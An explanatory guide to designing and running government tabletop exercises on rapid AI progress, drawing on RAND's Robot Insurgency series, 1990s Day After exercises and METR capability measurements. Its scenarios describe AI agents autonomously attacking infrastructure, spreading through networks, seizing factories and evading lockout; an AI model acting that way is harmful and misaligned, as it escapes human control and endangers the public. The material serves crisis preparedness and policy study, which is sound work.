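# Tabletop exercises on rapid AI progress with government officials

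## What these exercises are and where they come from

Tabletop exercises on rapid AI progress are meetings, usually a few hours long, in which officials and outside experts take assigned roles and decide how a government should respond to a fictional crisis caused by fast gains in AI capability. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025. The players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council. They hear that a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks are hitting other countries. They must advise the President before anyone knows who is responsible. When the committee meets again, a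 week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction) launched the attacks on their own, and have since spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. Across the four runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Robot Insurgency illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The scenario is the invented situation, including its assumptions about AI capability. A turn is one round of briefing, discussion and decision, after which the situation moves on; Robot Insurgency has two. An inject is new information that the organisers give players during the exercise, such as the news that AI agents were behind the attack. The facilitator leads the discussion and often plays a part as well, here the National Security Advisor who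 has called the meeting. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report on what players discussed and what follows from it. RAND's analysts go through the notes looking for, among other things, mentions of playbooks that players wished they had had, which are response plans written before the crisis that set out who does what and in which order.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which nobody carries out real operations. In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next, usually because an opposing team responds to them. Robot Insurgency is a tabletop exercise, since the rogue agents appear in the second turn whatever the players advised in the first. Organisers use the terms more loosely. RAND has called the same series exercises, games and simulations, so a reader learns more from checking whether decisions altered the story than from the label.

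### Exercises, forecasts and written scenarios

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, and later events can show it to be wrong. In an exercise, organisers assume the event happens and observe how people respond. Rich Girven, who works on the RAND series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Organisers do not always keep the two apart. In a speech published by ISIS Malaysia (2026), a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, the opening speaker at a Malaysian exercise fairly described it as a "strategic rehearsal" rather than a routine seminar. But the speaker also called the crises ahead "inevitable", which an exercise cannot establish. If every player treats a rogue AI as an emergency, that is evidence about the players and the offices they represent, but not about how likely a rogue AI is.

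Written scenario studies also describe invented futures, but they have no players. RAND has published one with eight futures, including "Cold War 2", in which many actors develop advanced AI and US rivals gain from it, and "The Corked Bottle", in which the world halts development after a large-scale malfunction. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) reports on a narrative by European AI researchers, set in 2031, in which the US vice president demands control of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and threatens to cut Europe off from American computing power. In such a text the writers decide how the Dutch, French and German leaders respond, whereas the organisers of an exercise invite participants to find out.

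### AGI, loss of control and the expectation of a crisis

Nearly all of the RAND material refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Smith and colleagues note that some researchers require human level or better at every intellectual task, while others care more about how quickly such a system could go far beyond human level. The disagreement affects play. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, US intelligence reports a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then a leading US company claims to have reached it already. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' views of how much time the government had left to act depended on how they defined AGI.

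Loss of control means that AI systems are acting outside anyone's control and nobody can readily stop them, as in the second turn of Robot Insurgency. Smith and colleagues admit that they don't know what form such an event would take, and say they chose the subject because the potential harm is so large. The seized factories and hijacked drones are therefore meant to give players something specific to react to.

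Smith and colleagues justify the exercises by arguing that the effects of AGI may be very large but are so uncertain in their details that the US government probably cannot deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and specific incidents that demand a response. Contingency planning is still possible, so the series is meant to identify what players needed to know, what tools they lacked and which plans they wished somebody had written. They also argue that games suit problems whose important factors nobody has yet identified.

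This view is plausible, and plenty of security policy has come about that way. But it is a premise of the series, and the exercises cannot test it. Every run starts with the crisis already under way, so the players cannot show whether a government would have acted sooner.

### The Day After, 1993 to 1996

The method is some thirty years older than the AI exercises. After the Soviet Union broke up, the US Air Force paid RAND to study what the spread of nuclear weapons would mean for American strategy. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, ran four series of exercises for it, on the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. 239 people took part, many in more than one series. About half (118, counting four from the Energy Department and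 its laboratories) came from the executive branch, the armed services, the intelligence agencies or Congress. The rest came mostly from RAND, defence consultancies and think tanks, with a few journalists. Some of the consultants had previously served in government.

Groups of six to twelve people acted as advisers to the President in a meeting like one senior officials might hold just before the National Security Council convenes. They went through three steps and wrote a decision memo to the President at the end of each.

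In the first step, "The Day Of", the nuclear status quo changed in some critical way, for example because a country acquired a weapon or threatened to use one. In the second, "The Day After", someone in the same scenario had used nuclear weapons. The third, "The Day Before", went back to months or years before the crisis, and the players considered what policies the United States could adopt today to make such a crisis less likely or less damaging.

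The third step, the return to the present, distinguishes the method from an ordinary crisis exercise. Once a weapon has gone off, a president has few options, most of them bad, whereas a planner reading the report in 1993 had years to act. The first two steps showed players vividly and specifically what they lacked, and the third turned this into advice that the Air Force could use. There is some sign that this worked. Although the exercises centred on the use of nuclear weapons, many players, according to Millot and colleagues, concluded that policy should concentrate on keeping such situations from becoming possible. Organisers of AI exercises now call this step backcasting. After the crisis, they ask players what earlier measures would have prevented or softened it.

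The RAND team had considered other ways of finding out what Washington thought, and its reasons for rejecting them still apply. A literature review would have covered only the small part of the policy community that publishes. Interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire needed a random sample, which the team had no way to draw. Its answers would also have depended heavily on the wording, and its percentages would have looked more exact than they were. The team also considered two-sided wargames, with one group playing the United States and another the new nuclear power. It rejected them because each game might go differently, making the results hard to compare, and because running the games would leave the researchers too busy to watch the players.

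With a fixed story, many groups face the same second turn and the organisers can compare their answers, but no group finds out whether its first decision would have worked. The AI exercises built on the Day After method have the same advantage and drawback.

Millot and colleagues deliberately chose players from across the political spectrum and said their findings had no statistical weight. They believed they had identified the main schools of thought that would dominate the debate in Washington in the near term. That claim seems about as strong as this kind of evidence can support.

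Two years later, RAND applied the method to a subject much closer to AI. In January 1995 the US Secretary of Defense set up a board on information warfare, a term that then covered both attacks on computer networks and the manipulation of public opinion. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes the exercise that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995 to support the board. The scenario was a conflict around 2000 between Iran and the United States with its allies, focused on a threat to Saudi Arabia. According to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996), the client was the Pentagon office responsible for command, control, communications and intelligence. The players included senior members of the national security community and executives from telecommunications and computer companies. The published summary does not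 include the number of government officials who took part.

Industry took part because private firms were building almost all of the networks in question, and organisers of AI exercises face the same situation with AI companies. Some of the results also resemble those of AI exercises. The players widely agreed that the government first had to decide who was in charge, and they wanted a single point of leadership in the Executive Office of the President. They disagreed about how far to combine domestic law enforcement with foreign intelligence. They doubted that shutting down an infrastructure would help as a defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it in a crisis. Thirty years later, players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown.

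*Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996), a brief on the same 1995 exercises, reports that players took the threat far more seriously as they learned about it and debated it. They may have been learning, or several hours inside a frightening story might make most people more worried, whatever the facts. The exercises were not designed to distinguish between these explanations, and the same is true of an AI exercise that leaves its players alarmed.

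### The method turned to AI

Role-play games about AI began in 2018, and Intelligence Rising, in which rival governments and companies compete to build advanced systems, developed from them. RAND's series on AGI, Infinite Potential, followed in 2025. Its players still act as the President's advisers, follow a fixed story and face a worse situation in the second turn. Each session lasts two hours, has ten to 16 players and requires no preparation, so that RAND can repeat it with many groups.

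The Day Before was a standard step in 1993 but has since become less common. In the AGI series, the facilitator asks players at the end to look back on their first decisions, but Smith and colleagues mention full backcasting only for "some iterations". RAND's analysts can still infer from the notes what players lacked, but that is different from hearing the players' own judgement about what to do now. Anyone commissioning an exercise should ask whether it includes this step.

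The Air Force and the Pentagon commissioned the exercises of the 1990s, but RAND started the AGI series itself and funds it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. Donors have no influence over the findings, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page. No government office asked for the series, so none is waiting for its results.

Girven reports that the team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 700 seats filled, or 13 to 14 players a run, which fits the format. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a web page online in 2026, mentions "hundreds" of simulations without defining what counts as one. Published reports cover far fewer runs. The reports on Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency cover ten in total. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen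 and colleagues, 2026) covers ten more, on a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

In 2026 the method reached Europe, where senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of their national cabinets. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on those three sessions, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a somewhat different format used in Canada in 2025, a full-day scenarios workshop that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, hosted in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. The workshop took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said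 it.

The table sets out the size and make-up of these exercises. A dash means that the published summary gives no figure.

| Exercise and organiser | Date | Length | Runs | Players | Officials among the players | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI national security scenarios workshop (CIGI and Privy Council Office, Canada) | 26 March 2025 | Full day | 1 | About 30 | Security and intelligence officials took part, alongside AI researchers and industry | CIGI |
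| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | From spring 2025; report 22 October 2025 | 2 hours | 4 | 50 | 17 current or former officials (34%) | Smith and colleagues |
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | Report 14 October 2025 | 2 hours | 6 | — | — | Predd and colleagues |
| Viral Uplift (RAND) | Report 6 April 2026 | 2 hours | 10 | 119 | Senior officials took part, alongside analysts and subject experts; share — | Shenk and colleagues |
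| Cabinet exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France (RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute, Mila) | Report 1 July 2026 | Two turns; hours — | 3 | 15 to 20 per run | All, at senior level | Shamir and colleagues |

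## Setting the question and writing the scenario

An organiser first decides what the exercise is for. The aim may be to explore an unfamiliar problem, train officials, test a written plan, or persuade officials that a risk deserves their attention. These aims call for different scenarios, players and notes, and a session that suits one can be nearly useless for another.

### What the exercise is for

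RAND's AGI series is exploratory, and an exploratory exercise needs a scenario that leaves the important questions open. If the first briefing tells players who launched an attack and which agency handles it, they have little left to discover. The players should be mixed, because an official from the Treasury and one from the armed forces will notice different gaps. Smith and colleagues invited policymakers without technical training in AI as well as specialists, for roughly this reason. Notes on the discussion matter more than the decisions. A question that several players ask and nobody can answer is a more useful finding than a seven-to-five vote for one option, since another dozen people might have voted the other way.

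A training exercise needs a scenario with a correct procedure, such as a series of calls that must be made in a certain order. The players must be the people who would make those calls, including the deputies who fill in during the summer holidays. An analyst who plays the Treasury Secretary may learn a lot about the Treasury, but this doesn't prepare the officials who work there. The useful record is feedback to each player on how they performed against a standard. Organisers should probably keep this feedback private, because officials who expect to read about their mistakes will say less.

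With rapid AI progress, there may be little procedure to teach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation that the US think tank held in Washington in April 2025. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". That is one person's impression, and the institute doesn't say how many people played or how many of them were officials. But if he is right, somebody has to write the procedure before officials can train on it. Drilling them in one the organisers made up for the day could teach them the wrong habits.

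To test a plan, an organiser has to decide beforehand what would count as failure. Suppose a playbook gives the energy department six hours to identify compromised control systems. The scenario should then include an attack on control systems, the players should include the people who would identify the compromised ones, and the notetaker should record clock times. The session can reveal that two offices each expect the other to act, but it cannot establish that six hours is realistic, since nobody inspects a real control system during the exercise.

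Bartels (2017), who designed national security games at RAND, makes a similar distinction in *Adding Shots on Target* between confirmatory and exploratory questions. A confirmatory question asks whether what happened in a game would also happen in the real world, while an exploratory one asks whether an insight from one game applies to other actors, places or technologies. She thinks confirmatory questions often need other methods, such as modelling, research into how an organisation has made past decisions, or military exercises with real forces.

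Games can still contribute to a test. Bartels describes a RAND team that had built a model of how a conflict might spread into space and wanted to check it before paying for the programming. The team asked subject-matter experts (she doesn't say how many were officials) to manage such a conflict in a short manual game. Players who felt at a disadvantage escalated, as the model predicted. They also took some actions purely to signal their intentions. The model had left out such actions, and the team decided it had to include them. The test was informative because the team had written down its expectations first.

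Persuasion is the purpose organisers are least likely to declare. An exercise meant to persuade needs a story that sceptics find credible, players senior enough for their attention to matter, and a record of what they believed before the session, just after it and some months later. Without that record, nobody can tell whether players changed their minds or just found the session exciting. The Washington simulation shows how easily persuasion mixes with inquiry. Players went through the institute's own research on AI risks before entering the crisis, which is sensible as teaching. But the institute also concluded from the session that current ways of responding to crises may not be fit for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. Players who have just been briefed on those threats are likely to agree, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond what was in the briefing.

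Other mixtures of purposes cause different problems. Officials who think they are being graded will hide the confusion that a tester most needs to see. A worst-case scenario that holds a minister's attention will produce measures suited to that scenario, which later readers may mistake for general priorities. Bartels warns that treating exploratory results as confirmation can end the search before anyone understands the problem, while taking a loose, exploratory approach to a confirmatory question leaves the analysis without focus. Smith and colleagues put off judging which policies are best until they have enough runs of one scenario to look for trends.

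The purpose also determines how much an organiser may change between runs. Bartels advises changing only the feature under study, as far as possible, and documenting any other changes. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency as it went along, to sharpen the discussion. Such changes do no harm when the aim is to collect ideas from 50 people, 17 of them current or former officials, but they would have made it harder to compare how four groups performed.

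A commissioning office can avoid most of this trouble if, before anyone drafts the scenario, it writes one sentence stating which decision or document the exercise should inform. It should also leave room in contracts and budgets for short follow-up studies, as Bartels recommends, because the most interesting question often emerges only during play.

### Staging the gain or staging the damage

A jump in AI capability is hard to build a crisis around because it may not disrupt anything for some time. A company can finish training a model that impresses its engineers while essential services, such as electricity, keep running normally.

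Organisers can build the scenario around the jump in AI capability itself, as RAND did in Two Moonshots with its reports of AGI in China and the United States. Players then have to decide whether to believe a claim and whether to act before anyone has been harmed. This is worth exploring because governments have little practice at it. The risk is that players spend the session debating what AGI means.

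The alternative is to stage an incident that the jump made possible, such as the attacks in Robot Insurgency or the engineered virus in Viral Uplift. Deaths and power cuts give every department something to do at once. But players can then fall back on what they know about cyberattacks or epidemics, and it may be hard to tell afterwards whether AI affected their advice. Organisers can check for this by rewriting the briefing with a human hacking group in place of the AI and showing it to a few colleagues. If the colleagues would give the same advice, the exercise is about cyberattacks rather than AI, and existing plans may cover much of it.

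The Institute for Security and Technology combined the two approaches. Players took the roles of US agencies and foreign governments, including China's, and began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had reached AGI. A real crisis might well be this confusing, but with so many developments in one session, it is hard to tell afterwards which one caused a particular reaction.

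Designers also choose whether AI capability stays fixed during play or advances. In a fixed snapshot, the systems don't improve, although players may learn more about them. This is reasonable when little time passes in the story, as in Robot Insurgency, whose two turns are a week apart. Even if the length of task that AI can handle doubled every three months, it would grow by only 5 or 6% in a week. Over six months it would quadruple, and a snapshot would leave out the exercise's main subject.

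If the AI model in the scenario advances during the exercise, the organiser needs a rule for how its capability changes from turn to turn. The rule may depend on the players' decisions, so that progress slows if they agree on a pause and speeds up if they fund a national programme. Intelligence Rising, in which governments and companies compete, works this way. Such a rule lets players see the consequences of their decisions, but those consequences, including whether a pause works, come from the organiser's own theory of AI progress.

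### The settings

The first setting is capability level. A list of tasks describes this better than the term "AGI", because players bring in the dispute over what that term means. The briefing might state that the system can find unknown flaws in common software, copy itself to rented servers and write convincing messages in forty languages, but cannot run a laboratory experiment without human help. The list needs to include limits because players will otherwise assume either that the AI can do anything or that it is a slightly better chatbot.

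A single level also suggests that an AI is equally good at everything, which present systems are not. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for AI agents working alone on the company's own research tasks. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. A scenario is therefore more realistic if its AI is excellent at one job and poor at a closely related one than if it excels at everything. Such an AI is also harder for players to deal with, because they can't infer from one success what it will do next.

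The speed of AI progress is separate from the level of capability it reaches. If a very capable system took ten years to arrive, governments would have time to pass laws and train staff, but if a less capable one arrived in a month, every office may be unprepared. Scenario writers can draw on an estimate from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks investigating how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remained in control of the work.

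Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and gives the view as her own. In a scenario, "twice the earlier rate" is more useful than "explosive growth" because players can calculate with it. They can ask whether, by the time a law that takes two years to pass is in place, AI would have made four years' ordinary progress.

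Players will next want to know who holds the system, because that determines what the government can do. If a domestic company holds it, the government can ask for information, send people to the site or look for legal powers to compel the firm. If a foreign state holds it, players will turn to intelligence, diplomacy and deterrence. Criminals can be hunted but are unlikely to negotiate in the public interest. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, nobody holds the system, which removes most of the usual options. Organisers who want to study company cooperation or export controls should choose a scenario in which someone does.

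Organisers can easily overlook visibility, because they know everything about the invented system and tend to pass it on to participants. Real governments may know much less. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind Anthropic's acceleration, and that the company finished training three of them between July and October 2026. People outside the company could not have learned about them by using its products. METR had extensive access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

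A government might obtain more information than METR was free to publish. Still, a scenario is generous if it gives the President's advisers a clear account of a secret model in the first ten minutes. This may be justified if the organiser wants to spend the time on options. Otherwise, the briefing can come from a company with an interest in the outcome, a leak of uncertain origin, or two intelligence agencies that disagree.

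The size of the lead between rivals affects whether players think they have time to be cautious. A briefing should give the lead in months and say how confident the intelligence agencies are in it, because players face a different decision if a reported six-month lead might be no lead at all. A lead of a given length is also a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. If a measure of capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every three months, the rival has a quarter. Fast progress may therefore give players a reason to hurry and also a reason to believe that the leader can take a few weeks for safety tests.

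The last setting is whether the model's weights are public. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Once the weights are on the internet, a government order to shut down the developer's servers will achieve almost nothing, because copies will run elsewhere. The lead between rivals also shrinks, at least for that model. But defenders everywhere can study the model and use it themselves. Theft is an intermediate case, in which one more party has the weights and the owner may not know. Many of the measures that players try first, such as calling the company's chief executive, depend on this setting, so an organiser should decide it before the session, even if the players never ask about it.

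All of these belong on a sheet for the expert who briefs the players and answers their questions. Without the sheet, the expert will invent answers, and different groups will face different scenarios under the same title.

In RAND's exercise, Smith and colleagues set play 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that technology, geopolitics and known vulnerabilities are otherwise much as they are today. This rule saves a lot of explaining and lets players use what they know from their jobs, but it becomes less plausible the faster AI improves. If an AI can break into power systems by next year, other AIs may be able to repair the power companies' software, and government analysts would have better tools too. A scenario that gives only the attacker new technology makes the attacker look stronger than it might be. Organisers can reduce this distortion by adding one or two improvements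 to the defences.

### From a measurement to a date in the story

An organiser can use METR's time horizon to estimate how capable an AI should be in a scenario set 12 to 18 months ahead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks which an AI completes with a 50% success rate. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. An AI with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person two working days, however long the AI itself takes.

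In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as 16 hours or more. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at that time. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains why: most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, and models had nearly exhausted even an enlarged set.

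If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its value after t days is 16 × 2^(t/d) hours, where d is the doubling time in days. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The estimate is 89 days if the trend starts in 2024 and 196 days over the whole series since 2019. These rates lead to very different systems:

| Doubling time | Trend fitted to models | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 18 months |
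|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | about 275 hours (7 working weeks) | about 1,140 hours (28 working weeks) |
| 131 days | since 2023 | about 110 hours (under 3 working weeks) | about 290 hours (7 working weeks) |
| 196 days | since 2019 | about 58 hours (a week and a half) | about 111 hours (under 3 working weeks) |

The highest figure is about 20 times the lowest, although all of them fall within RAND's window and use the same starting point. Setting the scenario 18 months ahead instead of 12 changes the figure about as much as moving up one row. An organiser who uses the May measurement as the starting point for a December session also has to add the seven months in between to the 12 or 18.

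A simple scenario shows how this affects play. In turn 1, a power company finds an AI agent inside its control network. In turn 2, set a week later, the company has locked the agent out, and similar intrusions have appeared at several other companies.

At 58 hours, the agent might manage a single break-in, with a fair chance of failing. A campaign against several companies would probably need people to choose the targets and rescue failed attempts. The writer should therefore put a human team behind the campaign, and turn 2 can cover finding that team, sanctions or arrests. At about 110 hours, one skilled person running many copies of the agent could perhaps do work that once required a large organisation. Players in turn 1 could then no longer infer from the attack's size that a state was responsible, and the intelligence briefing should reflect this.

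With a horizon of 275 to 290 hours, the agent could plausibly find a new way in after the company has locked it out. Turn 2 can open with the news that the first response failed, and players have to consider whether to disconnect parts of the grid. At 1,140 hours, more than half a year of human work, the agent might build its own tools and keep a campaign going without human help, so there may be no one to deter or arrest. A second turn like the one in Robot Insurgency is then easier to believe. At an 89-day doubling time, the horizon would also grow another 17-fold in the year it might take to hire a team or pass a law, so a plan made for the present attacker would be out of date before it was ready.

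These descriptions are judgements about what a given amount of software work would allow, and a cybersecurity specialist should check them. At a 50% success rate, ten independent attempts at a task produce at least one success 99.9% of the time, but a plan that needs five such tasks to succeed on the first try works about 3% of the time. (Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that fails at a task once is likely to fail at it again.) An attacker who can retry without penalty is therefore more dangerous than the 50% horizon would lead players to expect, and a government that relies on an AI to defend a hospital is less safe. An 80% horizon is more suitable for tasks where failure has serious consequences. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a quarter of the 50% figure.

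In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 16 hours might then be 7 or 37, and the middle figure for 12 months, 110 hours, might be anything from 48 to about 250, a range almost as wide as the spread from the three doubling times.

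Another problem with long extrapolations is that the same proportional increase in time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. A doubling time that includes the easy stretch may underestimate how long the next tenfold increase will take.

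METR has since extended the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, although METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An organiser should replace the 16 hours in the formula with the latest figure, and should be slower to assume that an AI with a long horizon in software also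 has good strategic judgement, because a rogue AI would need both to outwit a cabinet.

### One scenario or a range

A single vivid scenario has practical advantages. It fits into two hours, and the organisers can polish its details and compare groups that faced the same events. Players also respond more readily to a burning factory than to a chart with three lines. But each detail that makes the scenario more gripping also makes it less likely. If it depends on five independent developments, each with an even chance, the full scenario has about a 3% chance of happening. Advice that only makes sense when all five happen is rarely useful, and a group that has spent the afternoon absorbed in the scenario will find this hard to notice.

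The evidence at the end of 2026 supports a wide range of speeds of AI progress. Naam's findings fall near the slow end. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own work, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's measure are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so it is partly his own estimate.

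OpenAI itself reports faster progress. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures suggest that agents succeed half the time on real research tasks of about two hours, compared with 16 hours or more on METR's tasks. If an organiser starts from two hours and uses the 131-day doubling time, an AI a year later handles tasks of about 14 hours, which is less than METR had already measured on its own tasks in May. The choice of starting point therefore matters at least as much as the choice of trend. The lower figure seems the better guide for a scenario about AI research inside a company. METR's tasks are probably a closer match for attacks on software, where an attacker can see at once whether something worked.

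At the fast end, Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The extrapolation rests on one company's index, but informed people now discuss the possibility seriously, which is reason enough to have a scenario for it. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, justify RAND's programme with a similar argument. They regard AGI as technically credible and its timing as uncertain, and think that assuming otherwise would leave the United States without ideas when it arrived.

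That argument supports including fast scenarios, but not using only fast ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi, who considers superintelligence in 2027 a substantial possibility, argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it assumes the decisive events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. He also allows for a world in which companies or governments slow development on purpose. A deliberate slowdown deserves its own scenario, since Anthropic's chief executive called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown that several rival companies supported and President Trump opposed. Officials in that scenario would have to verify a pause and decide what to do about a firm that broke it.

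Few offices can convene senior officials four times. The Canadian workshop fitted five scenarios into one day, which left less time for each. Another solution is to give two groups the same incident and vary only the speed of AI progress. One group is told that the attacking AI is likely to stay as it is for two years, and the other that a system several times as capable will appear within six months. Measures that both groups recommend are good candidates for early funding. Where the groups differ, the organiser has found a decision that depends on the pace of AI, and the sponsor knows which measurements to follow. Bartels recommends this kind of comparison, in which the games differ in only one respect. Two groups are too few to prove much, but they can show a planner which advice could easily change.

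### How quickly a scenario ages

The first turn of Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 or early 2026, which has already passed. RAND published its report on 22 October 2025, just before the story begins. The first groups played in spring 2025, less than a year before the fictional attack, so the scenario either was written some months before the sessions or departs from RAND's own rule of 12 to 18 months.

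The trend in METR's time-horizon measure gives a rough idea of how long a scenario stays current. Suppose a scenario needs a technical revision once the AI time horizon has grown fourfold, or doubled twice. That takes about six months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, nine months at 131 days, and thirteen months at 196 days. Recruiting officials, running several sessions and getting a report through review can easily take that long. METR warns that its tracker may cover a new model late or not at all, so the newest figure may be for a system that companies have already surpassed.

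Events can also make a scenario outdated. In 2025, players had to accept as a premise that an AI agent would attack computer systems without orders. By the end of 2026, autonomous agents had been involved in several widely reported hacking incidents, including the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, after which OpenAI moved more researchers into safety work. Players who have read about these incidents will ask better questions, but they may also spend the first turn arguing that the fictional attack should resemble the real ones.

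Some parts of a scenario age more slowly. The question of who is in charge, for example, already came up in RAND's 1995 information warfare exercises. It therefore makes sense to keep the parts that date quickly, such as the capability list, the speed of AI progress and the gap between rivals, on a separate page that a technical adviser revises before each session, and to give the story's date as a number of months from the day of play. The revisions make later groups harder to compare with earlier ones. An organiser who needs the comparison can have another group, with a similar mix of officials, play the old version at the same time as the first group plays the new one.

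## Running and recording a session, with RAND's Robot Insurgency as the example

Once a scenario is ready, the organiser has to recruit players, keep a dozen people on the subject for two hours, and write up the discussion so that people who weren't there can use it. RAND's Robot Insurgency is a convenient example because Smith and colleagues published details of who played, how the session ran and what they did with the notes. The four runs took place over two months, each with different players.

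### Filling the seats

The team first looked for officials whose current or most recent office did significant work on AI policy. It then added officials from agencies whose national security duties AGI might affect, and then people recommended by other invitees or RAND's AI specialists. Policymakers interested in AI could come even if their last job had nothing to do with it. RAND invited people from the Department of Defense (which its report calls the Department of War), the State, Treasury and Commerce Departments and the intelligence agencies. Most of the serving officials who came were civil servants. The former officials included deputy secretaries, who rank second in a department.

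A session needs at least ten players, and RAND picked only dates when it was confident of getting ten people with varied backgrounds. A committee with six players would leave several departments unrepresented. According to the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), written for British emergency planners, people may well drop out at short notice, and unexpected guests sometimes turn up. RAND's fourth group had eleven players, so two cancellations would have put it below the minimum. An organiser should invite a few more people than the exercise needs and decide beforehand which roles one player can combine.

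| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |
| **Current or former officials** | 2 (14%) | 3 (23%) | 1 (8%) | 11 (100%) | 17 (34%) |

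The overall 34% share is misleading, because 11 of the 17 officials played in the fourth run. In the other three runs, officials held six of 39 places. The third group had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues also count serving and former officials together, so a reader cannot tell how many players would have helped respond to a real attack that year.

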